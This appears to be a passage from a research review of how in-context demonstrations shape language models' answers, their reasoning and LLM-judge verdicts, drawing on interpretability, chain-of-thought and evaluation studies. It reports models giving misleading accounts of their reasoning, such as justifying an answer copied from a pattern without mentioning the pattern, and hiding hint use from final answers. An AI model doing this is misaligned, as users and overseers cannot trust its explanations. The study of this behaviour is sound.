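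Ablations showed that the two kinds of head have different functions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the concept heads in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Switching off the token-level heads had the opposite effect. With 32 of them off, the model paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to copy, turning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, treated in the same way, rewrote a Python loop in a more compact but equivalent form.

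So a model can reproduce a demonstration's content without its wording. But the concept heads isolated in the experiments copy words and names that are a few tokens long, and the paraphrased sentences are individual examples from prompts designed to elicit copying. An argument such as "this reply helps someone make a poison, therefore it is unsafe" is longer, and the experiments don't show that any head copies one.

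### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. In response, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more probable.

To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. By their measure, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

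How much a model copies therefore depends on the balance between attention heads that promote repetition and those that reduce it. McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the suppression is strong or weak, so we can't use their work to predict whether a judge will repeat a given phrase.

The balance also makes ablation experiments harder to interpret, because a head can be important even if switching it off barely changes the output. When a researcher switches off a copying head, the suppressing head has less to suppress and stops pulling the score down, which hides part of the copying head's influence. In one narrow task, copy suppression accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the missing heads.

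### What older models took from demonstrations

The best-known experiments on how demonstrations affect answers date from 2021 and 2022. They used GPT-3 and other models of that generation, so their figures may not apply to current models. They also tested labels and short answers without justifications.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt and answers near its end. They gave a version with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to label others as positive or negative. When most of the examples had the same label, the model predicted that label far too often. But the last example could outweigh the majority. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative, although half of the test reviews were positive.

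The model also repeated factual answers. Zhao and colleagues gave it four completed statements of fact as demonstrations and an incomplete one to finish, such as "Obama was born in". The model's answer matched one of the four demonstration answers in 50.2% of cases, but the correct answer matched one in only 24.7%. The model overused the answer from the fourth demonstration by 16.1 percentage points and the answer from the first by 8.5.

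Despite this bias, the model's scores still separated good reviews from bad ones. With one sentiment prompt, it gave the positive label so much probability that the usual 50% threshold produced many false positives, but a threshold of 68% would have made it 94% accurate. To correct the bias, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", recorded the probability of each label, and rescaled the probabilities so that this empty input would favour neither label. The correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It has no obvious counterpart for justifications, because a judge can write any sentence and there is no short list of options to rescale.

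Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that wrong labels in demonstrations often do little damage, despite the influence demonstrations have. They tested six language models, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Using unrelated sentences as the example inputs reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. With the standard scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues conclude that the models used demonstrations mainly to recognise the type of input, the possible labels and the format. One exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly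 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. A prompt with correct labels can also have a majority label and always has a last one, so comparing it with a random-label prompt doesn't isolate the effect of either. If the demonstrations are a random sample, one will rarely resemble the new case closely, so the effect of such a resemblance is also hard to see in the average.

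In *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022), GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones when the demonstrations were chosen at random. Random labels did much more damage when the demonstrations were the ones most similar to each test sentence. The paper gives the example of a review that calls a product "a really cool player, but it's not worth the price". One demonstration said that the player was "not worth any price", and the model predicted that demonstration's label, whether it was "great" or "terrible".

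They then put the test sentence itself among the demonstrations. GPT-J repeated the sentence's label in 90.8% of cases when it was correct and in 73.9% when it was wrong. Without demonstrations, GPT-J chose the wrong label for only about 27% of the sentences in this dataset, so the demonstration had a large effect. The larger GPT-NeoX repeated the wrong label even more often, in 81.7% of cases.

Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. They had to reduce it because their method builds demonstrations from sentences similar to the input and gives them random labels. They replaced these sentences with ones that stood next to them in the source text. They also changed the labels "great" and "terrible" in the demonstrations to "good" and "bad", while the model still had to answer with the original words. On the same dataset, the two changes together raised GPT-J's accuracy from 62.1% to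 80.1%, and they report that the method needed both. The improvement from using synonyms suggests that some of the copying depended on the exact word, as it would with induction heads.

### Copying an example or applying its rule

In ordinary tests, a model that copies a similar example and a model that applies the right rule often give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the two answers differ. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one, "small" adds "-il", "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt demonstrates three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth on a new word, "wug":

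| | one | many |
|---|---|---|
| **small** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big** | zud-or-um | ? |

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Reusing the endings of the "big" example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct)).

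Of the 17 models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain these differences. Pythia-12B, a model from 2023, scored 0.80, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. When Pythia-12B wrote its answer freely, it produced the copied form in 47% of cases and the correct one in 3%. Qwen3-8B produced the correct form in 93% of cases and never the copied one.

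To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a few words at a time without deleting them. Pythia-2.8B normally made the copied answer about eight times as probable as the correct one. When it couldn't attend to the ending "-um" in the closest example, the correct answer became about 13 times as probable as the copied one. Qwen3-8B's answer depended on the word "many" in the question. With that word blocked, the model went from strongly favouring the correct answer to making the copied one about four times as probable.

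Suppressing copying didn't teach a model the rule. A model of 360 million parameters still never wrote the correct form after further training with a penalty that almost eliminated the attention of ten copying heads to the tempting ending. Training that included documents with definitions and questions about them worked much better. In SmolLM2-1.7B, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and by the end of training the model gave the correct form almost every time. But the benefit was largely limited to this kind of exercise. These results suggest that discouraging a judge from repeating a demonstration's sentence won't necessarily make it find the right reason.

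The task is artificial, the largest model has 13 billion parameters, and the answers are single invented words. But the design would work well for testing justifications. A developer could write a new case that shares vocabulary with one demonstration but falls under the rule illustrated by another, then check which reason the judge gives.

### When training encourages copying

Training can also make copying more likely. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts that contained demonstrations, and varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the case to be solved. The tasks were translation, writing database queries and converting sentences into a formal notation.

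Models trained with random demonstrations learned to make little use of examples, even when a very similar one was available later. Models trained with only the most similar demonstrations used good examples but tended to do worse when none was close, and they copied more. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained only on relevant examples has no reason to learn to tell them from irrelevant ones. Their contrasting mixture avoided both problems. In its main version, half of the training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar demonstration among random ones. The researchers also added some paraphrases of the case to be solved.

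Malu and colleagues measured copying by including a paraphrase of the test sentence among the demonstrations, then shuffling the translations so that no sentence kept its own. The copy score was the similarity between the model's output and the translation it matched best, excluding the one now paired with the paraphrase. During training, the score fell for models given random or contrasting demonstrations but stayed higher for those given only similar ones. Malu and colleagues describe the increase in copying as mild and treat the shuffled prompt as a stress test, since no real prompt would look like that.

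They also give two examples of copying from unshuffled prompts. In one, the model was asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, but it returned, word for word, the translation from a demonstration about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The two English sentences had only the word "Iraq" in common. The model trained on contrasting demonstrations tried to translate the actual sentence. The two examples show that a slight resemblance can be enough to cause copying, but not how often this happens.

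### Does the model infer the task instead?

The rival account is that demonstrations tell a model which task it faces, and the model then writes whatever is probable in that task. Min and colleagues cite a theoretical version from Xie and colleagues (2022), who treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept. Applied to a justification J, with demonstrations D, a new case x and possible tasks T, the idea can be written as

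p(J | D, x) = Σ_T p(J | T, x) · p(T | D, x).

The first factor is how probable the justification is in a given task, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrations, D. The second is how probable each task is, given the prompt. The demonstrations can therefore affect the justification only by making some tasks more probable than others. A judge might then write "gives instructions that could produce toxic gas" because people often give that reason when they assess advice about household chemicals. It would be just as likely to write this after a different demonstration that pointed to the same task.

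The findings of Min and colleagues fit this account well. A model that only needs to recognise that the task is sentiment classification can do so from the inputs and the list of labels, then label new reviews using what it learned in training. Alazraki and colleagues measured higher similarity when prompts contained justifications, but this doesn't settle whether the account is right, because their baseline prompts had no justifications to show a model what one should look like.

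Other results are harder to explain by task inference alone. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 93.4%, although the order contains no information about the task. The model might still infer the task but give too much weight to recent examples. The copying effect is also ambiguous, because if a demonstration labels a sentence "terrible", anyone who trusts the labels could reasonably give the same answer when the sentence is repeated. The mistranslated Iraq sentence is clearer evidence against task inference alone, because no plausible translation task would make a report about a prison fire the right output.

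For justifications, the two accounts make different predictions about several experiments:

| Change | If the judge copies | If the judge infers the task |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the demonstrations with others from the same task that give different reasons | Its reasons follow the new demonstrations | Its reasons stay much the same |
| Add an incidental detail to one example reason, such as "in a closed garage" | The detail appears in reasons for cases with no garage | The detail does not appear |
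| Change the order of the demonstrations | Its reasons move towards those of the later demonstrations | Its reasons change little |
| Block attention to one example reason while the judge writes | Overlap with that reason falls | Overlap hardly changes |

The swap baseline is a version of the first experiment that needs no new model runs. It subtracts the part of the similarity that task inference can explain, as long as the shown and unused demonstrations indicate the same task.

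The incidental detail is a cleaner test, because a sensible analysis of a case about a bathroom would not mention a garage. But it would miss a judge that copies only the general argument. Blocking has a different weakness, because later positions in the prompt may already hold information from the example reason by the time the judge starts to write.

Both processes could operate in the same justification. The judge might infer that it should name a danger, then take the words for that danger from the demonstration. To determine how much each process contributes, researchers would need to trace a copied reason through the model from the demonstration to the last word of the output. No circuit study appears to have done this for a whole justification. Even for Yang and colleagues' two-ending words, no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking.

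## Do zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts avoid the problem?

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations to copy, but the model may still repeat stock arguments learned in training instead of analysing the input. Asking for a chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the model will analyse the input either. If the prompt contains demonstrations, the model can copy their reasoning, or it can copy an answer and write new reasoning to defend it.

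The four kinds of prompt may therefore differ both in how accurate their answers are and in how far their reasoning draws on the case at hand. Most studies measure only accuracy, because a script can score final answers, whereas a person or another model has to read the reasoning. The table shows the accuracy results discussed below alongside the sources, other than the input, that a model's reasons could come from.

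| Prompt | Accuracy | Other possible sources of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, answer only | About as good as chain of thought outside mathematics and logic | Habits from training, if the model gives a reason after its answer |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | For strong models on mathematics, as good as few-shot chain of thought or better | Habits from training |
| Few-shot, answer only | Best on puzzles whose rule appears only in the demonstrations | Habits and the demonstrations' reasons, if the model gives a reason after its answer |
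| Few-shot chain of thought | Helps older and weaker models on mathematics | Habits, the demonstrations' reasons, and new arguments for a copied answer |

### Do demonstrations still improve the answers?

For strong recent models on mathematics problems, they mostly don't, as Cheng and colleagues found once they had corrected their scoring script.

The researchers also replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" to find out what the models used them for. With the original scoring script, GSM8K scores fell further with each replacement, first of the question, then of the worked answer and finally of the phrase "So the answer is". With all three replaced, scores were back at the zero-shot level. The closing phrase helped even on its own, presumably because it led the model to put its answer where the script looked for it.

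In another test, the researchers replaced half of the words in the demonstrations, shuffled them, or replaced them all. In most settings this did little harm, and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. Demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max usually worked better than ordinary ones, but seldom better than no demonstrations at all. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of demonstrations. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, benefited from demonstrations, perhaps because they supplied steps the models struggled to produce themselves.

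The evidence doesn't show that strong models ignore demonstrations, so they may still copy reasons from them. Llama 3.1 8B was almost equally accurate on GSM8K with eight demonstrations and with none, but many of its mistakes were different. The two prompts shared 91 errors, while 92 occurred only with the zero-shot prompt and 91 only with the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on many questions, although any change to the prompt might have had a similar effect.

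Cheng and colleagues also present attention maps in which Qwen2.5-7B attends little to the demonstrations. Each map shows either a single attention head or an average over all the heads in a layer, so the maps could easily miss a few induction heads that copy from the demonstrations. None of these tests compares the models' written reasoning with the reasoning in the demonstrations.

### When written reasoning makes answers worse

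Zheng and colleagues instead included demonstrations in every prompt and varied whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In each puzzle in their nine datasets, all the demonstrations follow one rule, such as a change to a grid or a translation into an invented language, and the model must apply that rule to a new input. On average, 16 models were 5.1 percentage points more accurate when they answered directly than when they used chain of thought. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of demonstrations, the gap widened as they added more.

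One possible reason is that written reasoning separates the demonstrations from the answer. To test this, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. It rose when they moved the models' own reasoning in front of the demonstrations, though not to the level of direct answers. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two datasets meaningless filler did less harm than real reasoning, even when the filler was longer.

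The models' reasoning was often wrong. On two datasets with known rules, models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it when Zheng and colleagues supplied it. The researchers then looked at the correct answers that models had reached with chain of thought. Sometimes the model had written the wrong rule but also got the answer right when it answered directly. This was 7.5 times as common on one dataset, and 3.6 times as common on the other, as writing the right rule but getting the direct answer wrong.

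This is one of the few studies relevant to the second question, because the researchers checked the written rule as well as the answer. Asking a model to reason was not enough to make its reasoning reliable, even when the demonstrations contained no reasoning to copy.

Whether a prompt needs demonstrations depends on the task, which is why one study found them unnecessary and the other found that models do best by answering directly from them. A model can solve a grade-school word problem without seeing another one, because the question contains all the facts and the model learned arithmetic in training. In the puzzles, only the demonstrations show the rule, so the model needs them.

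The effect of chain of thought also depends on the task. Sprague and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. In their own experiments, few-shot and zero-shot chain of thought performed similarly. They found that chain of thought mainly helps models carry out the steps of a calculation. This fits the puzzle study, where models were better at applying rules than at discovering them.

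A judge's prompt could resemble either kind of task. If its instructions fully define "unsafe", the model may not need examples. But if an organisation's standard appears only in the examples, removing them also removes the standard.

### What older models took from worked reasoning

*Text and Patterns* had reported similar experiments on 2022 models before Cheng and colleagues damaged their demonstrations. In these earlier experiments, the researchers altered the reasoning in the demonstrations and measured how many new problems the model solved. The table gives results for PaLM-62B, a Google model, on GSM8K and on a task of judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line."

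| Reasoning in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 71.1% |
| Original | 27.4% | 93.7% |
| Some names or numbers replaced with placeholders | 25.7% | 92.1% |
| False statements | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| Different people or objects from those in the question | 16.6% | 69.2% |
| Unusual word order | 23.2% | 68.3% |

False equations such as "5 + 3 = 7" hardly mattered in the arithmetic demonstrations, but when the demonstrations for the sport task named the wrong sport, PaLM did slightly worse than random guessing. In the sport task, the reasoning names the sport a person plays and the sport an action belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if they match. Naming the wrong sport disrupts the comparison that decides the answer, while a false equation still shows the model where a calculation belongs. Judging whether a reply is safe seems closer to the sport task, because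 the verdict also depends on connecting the right facts.

Prompts with mismatched objects show how demonstrations can lead a model away from its input. In these prompts, the question might be about toys while the reasoning was about cookies. PaLM often did the same with new questions, for instance by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. Because it copied the mismatch rather than the demonstrations' words, the error could be caught only by comparing the reasoning with the question.

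These results come from models that had trouble with grade-school arithmetic. The later experiments suggest that strong models depend much less on the content of worked solutions. But those experiments covered only mathematics, where false reasoning in the solutions did little harm even in 2022.

### New arguments for a copied answer

A model can base its answer on the demonstrations without copying any of their reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) for a new question too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the option by its content.

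A model can copy its answer from the prompt examples and still write a new argument for it that is specific to the question. Neither an overlap score nor a search for stock phrases would detect this. Chain of thought may even make the copied answer harder to notice, because the reader sees an argument for it instead of a bare "(A)".

Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes prompts whose demonstrations had a black square beside each correct answer. The new question also had a square, but beside an option that might be wrong. When models switched to the marked option, the Qwen reasoning model mentioned the square 17% of the time, DeepSeek 25% and Gemini 35%. Models without reasoning training mentioned it considerably less often. In one case, Gemini wrote that its calculation favoured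 (A) but that it had to follow the examples and choose the marked option, so a user who read the explanation would know not to trust the answer.

Even when a model mentions an influence, the user may not see it. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts mentions of planted hints separately in the model's thinking and in its final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 95.5% of its thinking traces and 72.5% of its answers.

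These rates are far higher than those for the black square. A hint may be easier to acknowledge than a pattern the model has to pick up from demonstrations, but the two studies also used different models and counting methods. The counting method alone makes a large difference, as *Lie to Me* reports an overall rate of faithful reasoning of 69.7% with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another.

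### Do reasoning models benefit from demonstrations?

DeepSeek warned in its 2025 report on R1 that few-shot prompts could lower the model's performance, and it evaluated R1 without demonstrations. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers whether this happens because the usual demonstrations were older and contained worse reasoning than the new models could produce themselves.

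They tested this explanation with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved questions from a collection of 114,000 to use as demonstrations. Five reasoning models still did worse with the demonstrations than without them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8%.

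Wang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to models copying the steps of a similar question almost word for word, as if it were the same question. In their main example, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The new problem also involves these digits but is about numbers divisible by 22. The model's solution required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to each add up to 18, which the researchers describe as a misapplied step.

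But this conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The eight digits add up to 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because the total is even, and it is at most 26 − 10 = 16, so it has to be zero. The model may have copied the step without understanding why it holds, and it still had to make sure that the last digit was even. But the case is an unconvincing example of copying that produced a false statement.

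Another of their examples is stronger. In the new problem, people choose from 16 chairs in a row, and no three neighbouring chairs may all be chosen. The demonstration forbade certain pairs, and the model answered as if the new problem did too. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failure to transfer a method, but the model also seems to have copied the demonstration's constraint.

Individual cases can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from copying. In a further experiment, the researchers let a model write its reasoning with one demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before the model answered. Accuracy improved, but not to the zero-shot level. So some of the harm happens after the model has written its reasoning, and the rest presumably happens while it is writing.

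Demonstrations did help when the model first compared the old question with the new one and noted which methods carry over, then solved the new question without access to the old solution. With an extra round of self-correction, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher on AIME than with a zero-shot prompt. The result is encouraging, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 12 points is fewer than four problems.

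#### Many demonstrations

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, using up to 128 demonstrations with written reasoning. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, improved on mathematics with more demonstrations, while other models were unstable and often got worse. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128. With its thinking mode off, it solved only 65.8% with 128.

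The comparisons differ in ways that could explain this. The geometry result compares 128 demonstrations with 16, whereas Wang and colleagues compare up to three with none. A model might lose accuracy from the first few demonstrations and regain it from many more. Wang and colleagues also chose the most similar demonstrations. Chung and colleagues found that similar demonstrations helped models sort bank customers' messages by topic, but worked less well than dissimilar or unselected ones on reasoning tasks involving mathematics and detective stories.

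Chung and colleagues explain that similar questions can require different methods, much as the constructed bathroom case resembles its demonstration but needs a different verdict.

One of their experiments comes close to testing for copied reasoning. They kept every question and answer in the geometry demonstrations but replaced the reasoning in each with that from the first. A model that simply followed the visible reasoning would have seen the same, mostly irrelevant argument in every demonstration.

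| Model and demonstrations | Own reasoning in each | Same reasoning in all |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 128 | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, 16 | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, 128 | 73.1% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues take the lower scores at 128 demonstrations as evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations. The differences are small, amounting to 6 of the 479 geometry problems for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. The researchers also found that accuracy on reasoning tasks depended more on the order of the demonstrations when there were more of them, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

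The irrelevant argument did little harm to accuracy, and accuracy didn't change at all for the smaller model with 16 demonstrations. If the models had often repeated the argument and relied on it, accuracy should have collapsed. The result is therefore good evidence against widespread harmful copying by these two models on geometry, though we would have to compare the texts to see whether they repeated harmless parts of the argument.

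#### Copying from the problem itself

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did compare texts, but it measured copying from the problem, not from demonstrations. Its overlap rate has the same form as the overlap score but compares a model's reasoning with the whole prompt. The prompts were arithmetic problems hidden in long texts full of irrelevant numbers.

All seven reasoning models copied a lot from the prompt, and they copied more as the texts got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overlap, but the share of its three-token sequences that also appeared in the prompt still rose from 20.0% in texts of 8,000 tokens to 29.7% in texts of 64,000. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. In the longest texts, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences Qwen3.5-9B wrote were copied from the prompt.

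Copying from the problem can be exactly what a user wants, because a reason has to refer to the facts of the case. Fang and colleagues therefore separated the text that a model needed for the answer, which they call key evidence, from the irrelevant rest:

r = (overlap with the key evidence) / (overlap with the irrelevant text).

DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher ratio when it answered correctly, as did five of the other six models. When less than 40% of DeepSeek's ten-token sequences came from the prompt, its accuracy was between 55% and 64%. Above 40%, its accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while its reasoning nearly tripled in length.

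These are correlations, and a model may copy more text because it is already stuck. The researchers found the same pattern among problems with equal numbers of steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain it. They also trained models with a reward for overlap with the key evidence and a penalty for overlap with the rest. On five benchmarks, this raised average scores by up to 4.6 points more than ordinary training on correct answers, and the models copied less. This suggests that what models copy affects their scores, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using relevant text and how much from avoiding irrelevant text.

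The study doesn't report how often models copy from demonstrations, but researchers could adapt its ratio to measure this by dividing a justification's overlap with the new case by its overlap with the demonstrations. They would have to decide how to count phrases that occur in both, such as "toxic gas" in the bathroom example. Fang and colleagues had the same problem and didn't penalise models for copying a sequence that also appeared in the key evidence.

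### What takes the place of the demonstrations?

Without demonstrations, a model takes the form of its reasoning from arguments, phrases and preferences it learned in training, which can be just as formulaic as a copied example. This is why the similarity scores of Alazraki and colleagues needed a baseline.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes such a habit. The researchers asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes favoured "yes" or "no" for a whole type of question, and changed their arguments to justify the same answer to both versions. At least one argument had to be wrong, though each could look sensible on its own.

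A model may be biased towards an answer before it writes any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated a model's initial belief from the probability it gave each answer when it had to answer directly. These beliefs correlated with the reasoning the model then wrote and with how it used that reasoning to choose an answer. On this account, a chain of thought is partly a justification for the answer the model would have given without it.

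Writing out reasons can also strengthen a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports how strongly four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters favoured an option because of its position. In all four, the estimated bias was further from zero when the model had to explain its reasoning first. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14.

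Sometimes a model analyses the input but disregards the result. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on images with repeated elements, one of which differed from the others. In many of the reasoning traces examined, the model described the difference and even estimated the correct value, but then answered as if all the elements were the same. Bias was lower when models reasoned for longer, though the gains in accuracy diminished. The repeated pattern was part of the input, so a zero-shot prompt would not have removed it.

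Training on examples can cause the same fault as putting examples in the prompt. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) presents case studies of models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The models learned the wording of independent reasoning, such as "I should not let popular opinion influence my judgment", but followed it with no analysis of the question and a wrong answer. This fault did not depend on demonstrations in the prompt, so removing them would not fix it.

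The studies discussed here don't establish which of the four prompts gives the best-grounded reasons. To find out, researchers would have to run the same cases through all four, check whether each answer is right, and separately check whether the reason is true of the input and decides the case. For the answer-only prompts, they could ask for a reason after the answer. Without this comparison, a developer who removes the demonstrations knows that one source of bad reasons is gone, but not whether the reasons have improved.

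Demonstrations have an advantage over habits because the developer can read and edit them. To find the arguments a model learned in training, the developer has to collect its zero-shot reasons for many cases and look for those it gives regardless of the facts.

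## How do examples change what an LLM judge decides?

A developer needs to know which demonstrations are in a judge's prompt before editing them, but some evaluation tools choose them automatically. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes how this works in LangSmith, the company's platform for testing applications built on language models. When a person corrects a judge's score, LangSmith saves the case, the corrected score and any explanation the person wrote, then inserts them into the judge's prompt for later cases. It uses five corrections by default and picks them at random if the developer has collected more.

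A judge set up this way receives justifications as well as verdicts, because LangChain asks users to explain their corrections. The examples are all cases that the judge got wrong. If the judge is too lenient, most corrections will change an acceptance to a rejection, so most of the examples will be rejections. Even if a large collection of corrections is evenly split between two verdicts, five chosen at random will include at least four with the same verdict 37.5% of the time. The guide doesn't mention balancing the verdicts.

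### Three acceptances out of four

GPT-3 favoured the majority label among its prompt examples when it classified reviews, and Ahmad and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge does the same. In their pipeline, one model answers questions about short videos and a second, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each answer matches the correct one. The judge receives only text, and its verdict is "Yes" or "No", whichever has the higher logit.

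The researchers prepared sets of four demonstrations with different label balances. They took the demonstrations from the training data of NExT-QA, where correct answers are often several words long, and reused them for MSVD-QA, where most are a single word. For each dataset, two people who didn't know the judge's verdicts assessed 200 generated answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The answers were the same in every condition, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the demonstrations.

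| Acceptances among the four demonstrations | NExT-QA: accepted by judge | NExT-QA: false accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted by judge | MSVD-QA: false accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| Two | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| Two (another set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

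The human assessment accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The judge's acceptance rates were within 2.5 percentage points of these figures with three of the four example sets, including the one with mostly rejections. With the fourth set, which had three acceptances, the judge accepted far too many answers. On NExT-QA, it accepted 66 of the 87 answers that the human assessment had rejected (76%), compared with 38% to 46% with the other sets.

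The total number of errors hardly changed. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with the acceptance-heavy set and between 63 and 82 with the others. A developer who checked only how often the judge agreed with people would have seen nothing unusual. However, the errors no longer cancelled out, so the tested system's average score rose. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of the answers with the acceptance-heavy set and an average of 55.4% with the other three, so a team that switched to the acceptance-heavy set could have reported a gain of about 27 points without improving its system.

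Ahmad and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to the model that answered the questions. They argue that this changed the form of its answers elsewhere in the experiment, but they don't explain why the 200 checked answers did not change. The results on the full test sets may therefore partly reflect changes in the answers themselves, whereas those in the table should not.

### Why might the effect run in only one direction?

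Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations add a constant to one of the judge's two logits. Writing b for this constant, the judge accepts an answer when

ℓ(Yes) + b > ℓ(No).

b is positive when most demonstrations accept and negative when most reject. The researchers propose that the judge already tends to answer "Yes". A positive b would strengthen that tendency and turn many borderline rejections into acceptances, while a negative b would first have to cancel it. This is their interpretation, since they didn't record the logits.

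The paper's figures give little support to the explanation that the judge leans towards "Yes". With balanced demonstrations, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, so it showed no such lean there. A lean would also not be enough to explain why only the demonstrations favouring acceptance had an effect. Let m be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" before the demonstrations have their effect. Demonstrations that raise m by b change the verdict on answers with m between −b and 0, while demonstrations that lower m by b change it on answers with m between 0 and b. For only the first set to matter, either many answers must lie just below the threshold and few just above it, or the two sets must have shifted m by different amounts. Examining the logits would show which is true.

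Only one set had three acceptances, so something else about its four demonstrations could have contributed. It had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points because the pipeline's scores differ by only about 9 points between types of question. But those scores are for the questions being judged, and changing the questions in the demonstrations could have a larger effect.

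Better evidence comes from prompts with a single demonstration. Acceptance was 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the demonstration showed an acceptance rather than a rejection. However, each figure compares only two accepting demonstrations with two rejecting ones, and on NExT-QA one of the accepting demonstrations led to slightly fewer acceptances than one of the rejecting ones.

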